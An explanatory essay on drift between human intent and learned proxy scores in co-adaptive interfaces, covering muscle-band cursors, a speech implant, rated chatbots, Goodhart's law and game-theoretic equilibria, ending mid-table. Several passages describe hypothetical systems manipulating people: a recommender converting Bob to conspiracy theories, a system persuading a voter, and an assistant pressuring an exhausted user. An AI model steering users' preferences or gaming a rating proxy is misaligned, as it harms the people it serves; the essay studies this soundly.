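# Drift between human intent and learned signals when people and AI systems adapt to each other

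## The loop between a person and a learned interface

A learned interface is a device or program that uses a model fitted to data to turn what a person does into an action. Examples include wristbands that read muscle activity, brain implants that display attempted speech on a screen, and chat assistants. The person forms habits through practice, and the model may keep training on what the person produces. When each changes in response to the other, engineers call it co-adaptation. Co-adaptation can make an interface faster and better suited to its user, but the signals between person and model can also come to serve what the system can easily score instead of what the person wanted.

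### A cursor steered by the forearm

*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), a University of Washington thesis, describes an experiment with fourteen volunteers whose task was simple enough to show every part of the loop. Each volunteer wore 64 electrodes on the forearm, over a muscle that extends the wrist. A red target moved unpredictably around a screen for five minutes, and the volunteer tried to keep a blue cursor on it by tensing the forearm.

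The volunteer wants the cursor on the target. This is the *intent*, written g, which is the outcome a person is trying to bring about, whether or not the system can observe it. To move it there, the volunteer contracts some muscles and relaxes others. Electrodes pick up the electrical activity, and after filtering the computer has 64 numbers, updated 60 times a second. These numbers are the *signal*, x. A signal is anything the person gives the system to act on or learn from, so a gesture, a sentence or a star rating would also count.

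The *encoder*, E, which sits between g and x, is the person's way of turning intent into signals. Nobody can observe it directly, so Madduri estimated it by regressing muscle activity on what the volunteer could see (where the target was, how it moved, and how far off the cursor was). The cursor paths rebuilt from this estimate resembled the real ones fairly well, with an average R² of 0.72 for position.

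The *decoder*, D, is the learned part of the system, which turns signals into actions or outputs. Here it is a grid of 2 × 64 numbers. Multiplying it by the signal gives the cursor's velocity v, and adding up velocities gives the cursor's position, which is the *outcome*, y:

v = D·x

y(new) = y(old) + v·Δt

Δt is the time between cursor updates. Each trial starts with random values in D, so at first the cursor's movement has little to do with what the volunteers intend, and Madduri warned them to expect this.

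Roughly every 18 seconds (the software aimed at 20) the computer takes the latest 20 seconds of data and searches for the decoder that would have scored best on them. The *score*, r, is

r = −( ‖D·x − (g − y)/Δt‖² + λ‖D‖² )

Madduri writes the part in brackets as a cost to minimise, and the minus sign turns it into a score to raise. Its first term is the mismatch between the velocity that the decoder produces and the velocity that would put the cursor on the target in a single update. The second penalises large entries in D, and λ sets how heavily. The computer then blends the winner D* with the decoder already running:

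D(new) = α·D(old) + (1 − α)·D*

Madduri set α to 0.75 in half the trials and 0.25 in the other half. Volunteers tracked the target better at 0.75, the slower blend.

This r is a *proxy score*, the quantity that the system measures and optimises in place of the person's intent. It assumes that the volunteer wanted to head straight for the target at every instant, and it includes a penalty on large decoders, which was not part of the volunteers' intent. Finding out whether people got what they wanted requires a *reference measure*, an independent check that the system does not train on. Madduri used the average distance between cursor and target, which shrank significantly between the first 30 seconds of a trial and the last. This measure is only partly independent of the score, because both use the target position set by the experimenter.

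A tenfold increase in λ produced smaller decoders and changed the overall size of the volunteers' encoders, but tracking error stayed about the same. A term in the score that the volunteers could not see had changed how they used their muscles. Madduri also found that individuals differed in how they traded cursor speed against effort, which suggests that keeping the cursor on target was not all they wanted.

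### Why both sides change

Error can fall because the person learned, the decoder learned, or both. To test whether people had learned, Madduri compared the muscle activity at each electrode for each direction of movement at the start and end of a trial, and found significant changes in all fourteen volunteers. Volunteers also did better in the second block of eight trials than in the first, although both blocks used the same decoder settings. Every decoder restarted from random numbers in between, so the gain almost certainly came from the volunteers.

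People learn to control such a device much as they learn other motor skills. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, review experiments in which researchers suddenly rotate the relation between neural activity and cursor movement. The brain compensates within tens to hundreds of trials. Learning a new decoder from scratch takes days, as does learning any mapping that requires neurons to fire in combinations they do not normally produce. Once learned, a mapping can be recalled later and resists interference. People seem to learn the decoder's inverse, which gives the signal needed to produce each movement they want. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, describe an experiment with a fixed decoder driven by body movements, in which participants formed an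 internal model that moved toward this inverse.

Decoders also have to change because the signals they read, such as those from single neurons, are prone to drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues note in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that implants need frequent recalibration because changes in neural activity accumulate over time. Bodies and brains also differ, so a decoder that works well for one person may work badly for another. And a decoder fitted to recordings made in advance, with no feedback to the user, can perform worse than expected once the user sees the cursor and starts to correct it. Adaptive decoders don't work well for everyone, though. Madduri and colleagues cite a study of 168 first-time users of a scalp-electrode interface in which 22% never reached efficient control even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because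 they could not modulate the brain rhythms it used as input.

Some researchers doubt that the decoder needs to keep adapting. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) treats co-adaptation as one of several ways to search for the best pair of encoder and decoder. Under its assumptions, a person who learns a well-chosen fixed decoder performs at least as well as any pair that adapts together. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the person knows and shares the system's objective, and that the noise in the recordings is known and unchanging. The noise assumption fails where recordings drift for months. The paper is more persuasive in arguing that, when both sides change and performance rises, it is hard to tell real collaboration from a case in which one learner alone would have done as well.

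### From known targets to ratings

Outside the laboratory, no target on the screen shows what a person intends, so the system has to learn this from the person. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant used by a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used four small electrode arrays in his speech motor cortex to talk and to run his computer. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates the likely speech sounds, and language models assemble them into words. After each sentence he can correct the text, and he then rates it "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect".

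The ratings feed back into the decoder. When Card and colleagues retrained it on the accumulated recordings, they used sentences he had read from a screen and sentences of his own that he had confirmed as correct. His ratings are therefore also a signal, and the encoder is his standard for what counts as correct. The researchers asked him to be strict enough to distinguish "cat" from "cats". If he had become lenient, he would have marked wrong sentences as correct, and they would have entered the training data.

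His way of speaking changed too. At first he tried to produce sound, but over time, without being told to, he moved to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. The decoder kept fine-tuning itself in the background and worked throughout the change, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. The researchers measured accuracy with a copying task, in which he attempted sentences shown on a screen, so they knew exactly what he meant to say. Accuracy was above 99% of words at about 31 words a minute with voiced attempts, and 96.5% at about 50 words a minute with silent ones. He had given up a little accuracy for speed and comfort. His own ratings could not have measured that trade-off as clearly, because ratings vary with the length and topic of what he was saying. Copied sentences were used in later training, so the task is independent only in that the prompt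 fixes the intended words beforehand.

A chatbot trained on ratings runs on the same loop. A person wants something, such as a working spreadsheet formula, types a request, reads the reply and clicks a thumb up or down. The assistant acts on one signal, the request, and learns from another, the rating. A common method fits a model to predict people's ratings, then trains the assistant to give replies with high predicted ratings, using the prediction as r.

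| | Forearm cursor | Speech implant | Rated chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent g | cursor on the target | the sentence he means | a formula that works |
| Signal x | muscle activity | neural activity; ratings | the request; the rating |
| Encoder E | which muscles to tense | voiced or silent attempts; strictness in rating | wording; what earns a thumb up |
| Decoder D | 2 × 64 matrix | neural network and language models | the assistant |
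| Outcome y | cursor position | text on the screen | the reply |
| Proxy score r | velocity match, less a size penalty | match with prompted or confirmed text | predicted rating |
| Reference measure | distance to the target | accuracy on prompted sentences | whether the formula works |

The chatbot differs from the other two in three ways. Millions of people may share one decoder, so each adapts to an assistant that other people's ratings have shaped. The developer chooses when to retrain it, rather than updating it every 18 seconds. Most importantly, the developer does not know g. A user who clicks thumbs up on a formula may find out the next morning that it skips the last row, when the rating is already in the training data.

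### How the idea developed

The idea of controlling a device from the brain goes back to experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, which showed that animals can learn to control the firing of single neurons when a reward depends on it. *Naïve coadaptive cortical control* (2005) recounts this work and how it led Edward Schmidt to propose in 1980 that recordings from neurons might control external devices. For a long time, however, researchers treated what each neuron encoded as fixed. They recorded activity during natural arm movements, worked out what each neuron encoded, and predicted movement from it without showing the animal the predictions.

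In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, Taylor, Helms Tillery and Schwartz (2002) closed the loop by letting monkeys see the movements that their own neurons were producing. The cells changed their tuning, the directions of movement for which they fired most. Control algorithms that tracked these changes let the animals make long sequences of three-dimensional movements with far fewer cells than expected (about 18, according to University of Washington course slides), and accuracy improved with daily practice. A European Patent Office application with the same title in French, *Commande corticale directe de dispositifs neuroprothesiques en 3D* (2004), describes the algorithm as "coadaptive" because, over a series of tests, it gives more weight to the impulses that moved the object as desired.

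That method needs to know which movement the person wanted. In *Coadaptive Brain–Machine Interface via Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanna, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2009) let the decoder learn from the results of its interaction with the environment, without an explicit training signal. This makes their decoder more like a system that learns from approval.

Through the 2010s, most of the engineering effort went into closed-loop decoder adaptation, which updates a decoder while the person is using it. The blending rule in Madduri's experiment comes from SmoothBatch, an algorithm Orsborn and colleagues published in 2012. In 2013, Dangi and colleagues analysed how quickly such decoders converge and tested their predictions on monkeys. Later work kept performance steady for months.

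Researchers paid less attention to the human half of the loop. Millán (2015), in *Brain–Machine Interfaces*, had already used the subtitle "A Two-Learner System". Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *Brain-Machine Interfaces: A Tale of Two Learners*, complained that most studies tested new algorithms on stored recordings, which gives the subject no chance to learn, and that even work described as co-adaptive dealt mainly with the machine. The evidence for human learning came from small groups. Madduri's study had fourteen volunteers, a modest improvement, and none had a known motor disorder.

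### Where such interfaces are in use

By 2026, muscle-sensing controllers were on sale to consumers. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, names the Meta Neural Band and the Mudra Band for the Apple Watch, which let the wearer operate a device with slight finger movements. Gillam does not report how many people use these products or how much their decoders keep learning once someone wears them. Meta's research arm helped fund Madduri's experiment, and Amy Orsborn, one of the experiment's two senior researchers, advises Meta.

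Implants remain medical and rare. Gillam lists devices from Synchron and Neuralink that let paralysed patients control computers. The best-documented daily user by far is the man in the study by Card and colleagues. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, on some days for up to 19 hours without a break, and kept a full-time job throughout. He still needed a care partner to connect the wires to his skull each morning, and the computers filled a wheeled rack. Chat assistants need no such setup, and they reach far more people than wristbands and implants together.

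## What counts as drift from intent

*Drift from intent* is a pattern in which the proxy score holds or rises while success on the reference measure falls or lags behind. For example, if users' ratings of spreadsheet formulas climb for months while fewer of the formulas work, the fault lies in the feedback loop as a whole. A single thumbs up for a broken formula puts one wrong label into the training data, but that is a mistake rather than drift.

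Write r for the proxy score, as before, and q for success on the reference measure. Over some period they change by Δr and Δq. Drift from intent has occurred if either

Δr ≥ 0 and Δq < 0 (success falls), or

Δr > 0 and 0 ≤ Δq < k·Δr (success lags),

where k is the gain in success that came with each point of score in an earlier period.

The definition compares directions of change because score and success rarely share a unit. For instance, there is no known conversion between points of Madduri's score and centimetres of cursor error. Doubling a score or taking its logarithm doesn't change whether it rose, so a rising score with a falling success rate means the same thing on any such scale. Comparing levels would wrongly count some poor proxies as drift, such as a lenient score that is far above success from the first day and stays there for years.

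The lagging case is harder to establish. If success stays flat while the score rises, the directions of the two trends are enough to show drift. If success rises slowly, researchers also need k, which they have to estimate from a period when both were changing. Even then, a ceiling on success can look like a lag, because a person who already gets 98% of sentences right has almost no room to improve, while a predicted rating can keep rising.

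### Four cases that look alike

In an invented example, Rosa wears a band that reads her forearm muscles and turns gestures into commands for the lamps, blinds and heating in her flat. If the band does the wrong thing, she can cancel it with a tap. Its software keeps retraining, and the proxy score is the share of commands she doesn't cancel. Every three weeks a friend takes the reference measure. Rosa tells him what she wants before each of 100 commands, and he notes whether it happens. The software never receives his notes. He also keeps a list of what she wanted in each situation in week 1, such as the lamp at full brightness after dinner. The table shows four ways the next nine weeks could go, in percent of commands.

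| Case | Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 7 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from intent | Score: not cancelled | 80 | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| | Success: did what she wanted | 78 | 74 | 69 | 62 |
| Sensor drift | Score: not cancelled | 80 | 74 | 67 | 60 |
| | Success: did what she wanted | 78 | 71 | 65 | 57 |
| Recoding | Score: not cancelled | 80 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| | Success: did what she wanted | 78 | 74 | 79 | 80 |
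| Changed want | Score: not cancelled | 80 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| | Success: did what she wanted | 78 | 79 | 79 | 80 |
| | Success by the week-1 list | 78 | 70 | 61 | 54 |

In the drift case, Rosa finds cancelling a nuisance. When the band dims the lamp instead of lowering the blinds, she gets up and lowers the blinds herself. The software counts the command as a success, trains on it, and dims the lamp more readily the next time she makes that gesture. By week 10 she cancels 8 of every 100 commands, although 38 of every 100 go wrong.

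*Sensor drift* is a change in the recorded signal while the intent stays the same. For example, the band slips around Rosa's arm, and the same gesture produces different readings. Rosa still cancels wrong actions, so score and success fall together, and an engineer who watches only the score will notice. Sensor drift can also cause drift from intent, because if Rosa tires of cancelling, the score recovers while success stays low.

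*Recoding* is a change in which signal stands for which intent, and both sides follow it, so nothing is lost. When Rosa shortens a slow turn of the wrist to a flick, both measures dip until the software adapts. The man with the speech implant did something similar when he moved from voiced attempts to silent mouthing, but his case is less clear. He made more errors but spoke faster, producing roughly 48 correct words a minute instead of 31. Whether he lost anything depends on whether the reference measure is accuracy or correct words a minute. Either measure has to be based on outcomes, because an inverted mouse carries as much information as a normal one even though the cursor moves the wrong way.

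In the last case, Rosa comes to prefer a dim lamp after dinner, and the band dims it. Judged by the week-1 list, this looks like drift from intent because the score stays steady while success falls. Only her answers today can distinguish a change in her wishes from drift. Whether anyone could infer those wishes from her behaviour alone is a separate question.

Writers on chatbots use "drift" more broadly. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) applies it to replies that depend less and less on the user's current message and more on earlier conversation, while still seeming helpful. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels et al., 2026) uses it for a gradual, often unnoticed shift in a person's thinking or behavior away from a baseline. Both papers are conceptual and report no new measurements.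 Their definitions also include harmless cases. For example, an assistant that uses stored information about a user's job might count as drifting in Yao's sense, even if the user gets exactly what she asked for.

### Goodhart's law and the helpful user

The best-known idea related to drift from intent is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation, and distinguishes four variants.

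In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the option with the highest score also favors options whose noise raised their score. If goal and noise are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the expected noise. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects the forecast, but the chosen option is still worth less than its score on average.

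With normally distributed noise, harder selection keeps improving results, but by less than the scores suggest. Results can be worse with other kinds of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which is how often very large errors occur. Long tails make harm more likely. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. These forms correspond closely to success that lags and success that falls.

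The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track damage. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a kind of reply that no rater had seen. In the *causal* variant, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the relationship. A teacher who drills test-taking skills may raise marks but weaken the connection between marks on different tests. If the makers of Rosa's band moved the cancel control somewhere awkward, she would cancel less often, but nothing else would improve.

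The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. Its standard example is a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Rosa fits this variant badly. She isn't trying to manipulate the score and may not know it exists. The score also stands for her goal, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme the goal belongs to the party that sets the measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and including Rosa would make it broader.

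In co-adaptation, the person also helps satisfy the proxy. Users drop commands that tend to fail, reword requests until they get an acceptable answer, or stop correcting small errors. These are sensible ways to live with an imperfect device, but they all raise the score, and can do so even if the decoder never changes. With the software frozen, Rosa could stop cancelling, and her score would rise while her success rate stayed flat. People can also help satisfy the proxy without knowing the score's terms, as Madduri's volunteers did with a hidden size penalty, although they tracked the target no worse and so had not drifted.

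Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the worry to whole societies under the heading "You get what you measure". A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because a vote is quick to observe. No quick measurement shows whether it has helped Bob work out if he should vote for her. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. He thinks people will repair their proxies for a while, until the systems grow too complex to correct. The essay is a forecast without data. Its most useful point for learned interfaces is that some easily measured goals concern the user's own judgement. If a system makes Bob feel certain, it also affects the judgement he would need to notice the mistake.

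### When the wish itself moves

The hardest objection to the whole idea of drift from intent runs as follows.

1. Drift from intent is a growing gap between what a person gets and what the person wants.
2. To measure the gap, someone has to decide which of the person's wishes count, the earlier or the later ones.
3. People's wishes change while they use a system.
4. The system causes part of that change.
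5. Wishes held at one time have no better claim to be the standard than wishes held at another.

A falling reference measure therefore shows only that a person's earlier and later views differ, and calling this "drift" favors the earlier view.

There is good psychological evidence that people's wishes change and that use changes them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values, and these layers can conflict. Hunger, fatigue and age all affect what people choose. People also often come to value an option more after picking it, mostly when their original preference was weak. The way a question is worded can affect the answer too. People judge a medical treatment more favorably if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate, although the two carry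 the same information. Rosa's friend may therefore influence the answers he writes down.

The argument depends most on the claim that no moment has priority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this claim with a formal model. At each step a person has a state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function, a rule that scores each of the system's actions. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind, so the same action can get different scores from the same person on different days.

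The main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them converts him, and he then rates seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. The totals over three steps depend on whether they are calculated with the original Bob's ratings or the converted Bob's.

| Wishes that count | Show conspiracies at every step | Never show them |
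|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 |
| Current, at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Final | 300 | 30 |

If current wishes count, converting Bob scores higher than not converting him only from three steps onward. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and not converting him scores 20. If final wishes count, converting him scores higher even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider this second standard close to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons. In an everyday example invented by Yao, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to write a report at midnight. The assistant keeps pressing until the user gives in, finishes in half an hour and feels proud. By the user's final wishes, the assistant did well.

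Relying on initial wishes also has problems, though it looks safer. If Bob starts out as a believer, a system that serves his initial wishes has reason to keep him one, and even to draw him back if he stops believing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related worry, that a system tied to people's past preferences goes steadily out of date as they and their society change. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

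The numbers in Bob's case are not enough to show that converting him to conspiracy theories is bad, because Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a case that many people would judge differently. Diana lies tired on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would favour nudging Diana and oppose converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing.

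For many interfaces, this weakens the idea of drift very little. Someone who wants a cursor on a target, or a particular sentence on a screen, forms that wish before giving the signal and still holds it when the result appears a few seconds later. Choosing reshapes weak or uncertain preferences most, and these are more common in conversations about jobs, relationships or politics than in steering a cursor.

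Noise can also look like a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons throughout the study. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Over time, some came to weigh fewer factors, while others answered less consistently. Deciding who gets a kidney is harder than choosing a lamp setting, so these rates may not apply to everyday devices. But the study shows that one changed answer is weak evidence of a changed wish, and that researchers need to repeat questions within a session to learn how much a person's answers vary when their wishes haven't changed.

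Kanwal and Tran accept the objection's premises but would let a system influence people within limits. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict that builds up between a person's momentary wants and deeper commitments. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person, looking back from where they ended up, would regret the whole course of events. Reflective endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion, because he regrets nothing afterward. Kanwal and Tran want to combine it with limits on manipulation, so their proposal depends on whether someone can measure manipulation. They have only sketched the proposal and have not tested it on users.

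Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to act only where every version of the person would rate the result at least as high as inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that this will often mean doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues concede the point. The idea works better for detecting drift than for deciding what a system may do. If Rosa's band dims the lamp when she wanted the blinds down, it has failed by both her week-1 wishes and her current ones. If its success rate falls by both standards, it has drifted from her intent, whichever version of Rosa has authority. When the two standards give different results, as they do after her taste in lighting changes, the success rates cannot show whether the system has drifted, and someone has to find out what changed her mind. This rule alone cannot establish that a system that deliberately changed Bob's preferences has drifted, but it does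 show where to look.

### Three hard cases

All three of these cases are invented.

Tomas speaks through a decoder that garbles names. He gradually stops telling stories about his family, and his sentences become short and plain. The decoder's accuracy on the sentences he attempts rises, and he rates them as correct, so a reference measure that covers only those sentences would miss the loss. If intent is defined as the outcome a person is trying to bring about, the decoder still seems to meet his intent, because he no longer tries to tell the stories. The better test is to give him a week with a helper who can type names. If he tells the stories again, he wanted to tell them all along, and success should have counted what he had given up saying. If he doesn't, his wishes have narrowed to fit the device, and only the record of what he wanted at the start will show the change.

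Ines writes emails with an assistant that proposes whole sentences. In the first month she rewrites most of them. By the sixth she accepts nearly all and says they are better than her own, so her acceptance rate, the proxy score, has risen. Suppose she noted the point of each email before seeing any suggestion. If the emails still make those points, she has changed her style and lost nothing. If they make blander points and she has stopped minding, what she wants now differs from what she wanted before. Her liking for the sentences is then poor evidence that they are better, because people tend to value what they have already chosen. She could compare old drafts of her own with suggested versions, without knowing which is which. If she still prefers the suggested versions, that probably reflects the writing more than her habit of accepting it, though months of reading the assistant's prose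 may also have shaped her taste.

Jun types "the usual, minus Leeds" to an assistant and gets the regional sales table he needs, though his colleagues cannot make sense of the request. By Yao's definition this could count as drift, because the reply depends far more on past conversations than on the message. But Jun gets the right table, so it is recoding. An outside rater judging the reply by the words alone might mark it as a failure, so outside raters are a bad reference measure here unless Jun first tells them what he wanted. The shorthand does leave the assistant more to guess. If the company opens a second office in Leeds and Jun means to leave out only one of them, he may accept a table that omits both without noticing. From then on, the assistant would learn the wrong thing from both his message and his approval.

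## Where two learners settle

Jun and his assistant arrived at a shorthand that gets him the right table. Rosa and her band are heading for an arrangement in which the lamp dims, the blinds stay up and she no longer bothers to cancel. Either arrangement could last, because neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Game theorists call such a state an *equilibrium*, and a pair can reach one without the person getting what they want. The mathematics of coupled learners helps to explain why some pairs never settle, and why others settle on behaviour that serves the system's score better than it serves the person.

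### Two learners and one error

Suppose someone wants to put a cursor at position g. The simplest linear encoder adds an offset a to the intent, so the signal is x = g + a. The simplest linear decoder adds an offset b to the signal, so the cursor lands at y = x + b. The encoder and decoder share one error, e = y − g = a + b. At first, the person's muscle signals are 8 cm too far to the right and the decoder doesn't correct them, so a = 8 and b = 0.

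After each attempt, both sides correct. The person removes a share p of the error by changing a, and the decoder removes a share q by changing b:

a(new) = a − p·e

b(new) = b − q·e

e(new) = (1 − p − q)·e

The shares p and q are the learning rates, and their sum decides what happens.

| Person's rate p | Decoder's rate q | Error on five successive attempts (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
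| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8, −4.8, 2.9, −1.7, 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8, −8, 8, −8, 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 8, −10.4, 13.5, −17.6, 22.8 |

If the two learning rates, p and q, add up to less than 1, the error shrinks smoothly. If the sum is between 1 and 2, the cursor swings from side to side but still converges on the target. At exactly 2 it swings forever. For example, if both rates are 1, either learner would hit the target on the next attempt if the other did not adapt, but together they overshoot every time. Above 2 the swings grow. A person with a rate of 0.8 and a decoder with a rate of 1.5 would each settle if only one of them were learning, but when both learn, the rates add up to 2.3 and the error grows.

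Random errors make fast learning less accurate, even when the pair converges. If each attempt also misses by a random amount with spread σ, both learners correct for that miss too. In the long run, their shared offset varies around zero with a spread of σ·√(k/(2 − k)), where k = p + q. The spread is 0.58σ when k is 0.5 and 2σ when k is 1.6.

The rates also determine how the two learners split the correction, with the person making p/(p + q) of it. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the person corrects 3.2 of the 8 cm and the decoder corrects the other 4.8. With rates of 0.05 and 0.45, the error falls along the same curve, but the person corrects only 0.8 cm and would face almost all of the original error again if someone replaced the decoder.

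Real learners are less regular than this, since people change their rate of learning as they tire, get bored or notice a pattern. But the formal study of the problem began with linear models. In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (2017), Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues used two interacting linear learners, one human and one machine, as the example for what they called the first generic formulation of co-adaptive learning. Dadarlat and colleagues conclude from such models that a co-adaptive system can become unstable if the algorithm's learning rate and the user's do not match. They also give experimental evidence that retraining a decoder from scratch every day disrupts the user's learning, whereas occasional adaptation leaves users with signs of skill similar to those that develop with a fixed decoder.

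Merel and colleagues point out that slowing the decoder down makes it lag behind a user who is trying things out. The user may test a new strategy and drop it before the decoder has responded.

### Whether the decoder needs to learn at all

If two learners can chase each other, one answer is to stop the decoder from learning. Merel and colleagues' claim that a fixed decoder can do at least as well as co-adaptation rests on a short argument. Write f(E, D) for the average squared error of an encoder and decoder together. Whatever route co-adaptation takes, it ends at some pair, E_end and D_end. Now freeze D_end and let the person learn it fully. The error can only fall or stay the same. Next, replace D_end with the decoder that works best for a person who will learn it fully. Again the error can only fall or stay the same:

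f(E_end, D_end) ≥ min over E of f(E, D_end) ≥ min over D of [ min over E of f(E, D) ]

The right-hand side is the result of pairing the best fixed decoder with a user who has fully learned to use it. The inequality holds for any f, so whether it applies in practice depends only on whether its premises fit real users.

Merel and colleagues modeled the problem with a Kalman filter, a standard decoder that combines the latest signal with its own previous estimate. They penalized encoders that would need implausibly strong or unnatural neural activity, because otherwise the best encoder would use infinitely strong signals. In this model, the person improves the encoder E for the current decoder D, then the computer improves D for the current E, and so on in turn. A computer can run both steps in advance and give the person the finished decoder. In simulations with up to 200 neural channels and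 three dimensions of movement, different random starts led to different encoders and decoders with the same error. For example, flipping the sign of both the encoder and the decoder leaves the error unchanged because the two inversions cancel out. The model therefore has many equally good codes, which makes harmless recoding possible.

They say the plan could fail if the optimisation is too hard to compute, or if the user's objective or the limits on what the user can learn are unknown. They reply that co-adaptation depends on the same unknowns, only less openly. That is fair for the user's objective but less convincing for the limits on learning, because an adaptive decoder can respond to an encoder that its designers did not foresee, while a computed decoder is only as good as their forecast. The argument also compares end points without considering how long it takes to reach them. A fixed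 decoder that is better in theory could still be the worse choice if a patient needs three weeks to learn it and another decoder works by the afternoon.

In their experiment, four people moved their arms in front of a motion-tracking camera, and software turned the movements into six channels of noisy, simulated neural signals that drove a cursor left and right. The natural way to steer, moving both hands left or right, fed the noisy channels. A cleaner channel carried a less obvious movement, such as the height of the right hand. The researchers gave each person a decoder fitted to natural movements and, separately, a computed decoder that relied on the cleaner channels. After a few minutes of free practice, people generally hit more targets per minute with the computed one. The exception was a condition where two of them had steered with one hand from the start, which happened to drive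 the clean channel. So people can learn a strange fixed decoder in minutes, at least in one dimension. But the researchers never ran a decoder that adapted alongside the person, so the experiment did not test the claim that co-adaptation cannot win.

### When the two have different costs

In the cases so far, the person and the decoder have been reducing the same error. Once the system optimises anything else, the two are playing a game in the mathematical sense, where each picks an action and each one's loss depends on both actions.

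Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built the smallest possible version and recruited people online to play it. A participant moved a mouse or a finger left and right, which set a number h between −1 and 1. The machine set another number, m, which the participant never saw. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

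c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

where c_H belongs to the human and c_M to the machine. Because the experimenters assigned the intent, c_H is an exact reference measure, which is rare in this field.

At a *Nash equilibrium*, each side's action is the best reply to the other's. Setting the derivative of each side's cost with respect to that side's own action to zero gives h = m/3 − 2/15 for the person and m = h for the machine. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2.

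A *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, arises when one side leads, choosing its action in the knowledge that the other will reply. Suppose the person leads. The machine always replies with m = h, so the person's cost becomes

c_H(h, h) = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2. The machine's reply is 0.2 as well. Putting the outcomes from the paper back into the two cost functions gives the following costs, in which lower is better.

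| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for the person | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (explained below) | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Best possible for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Leading nearly halves the person's cost and costs the machine nothing.

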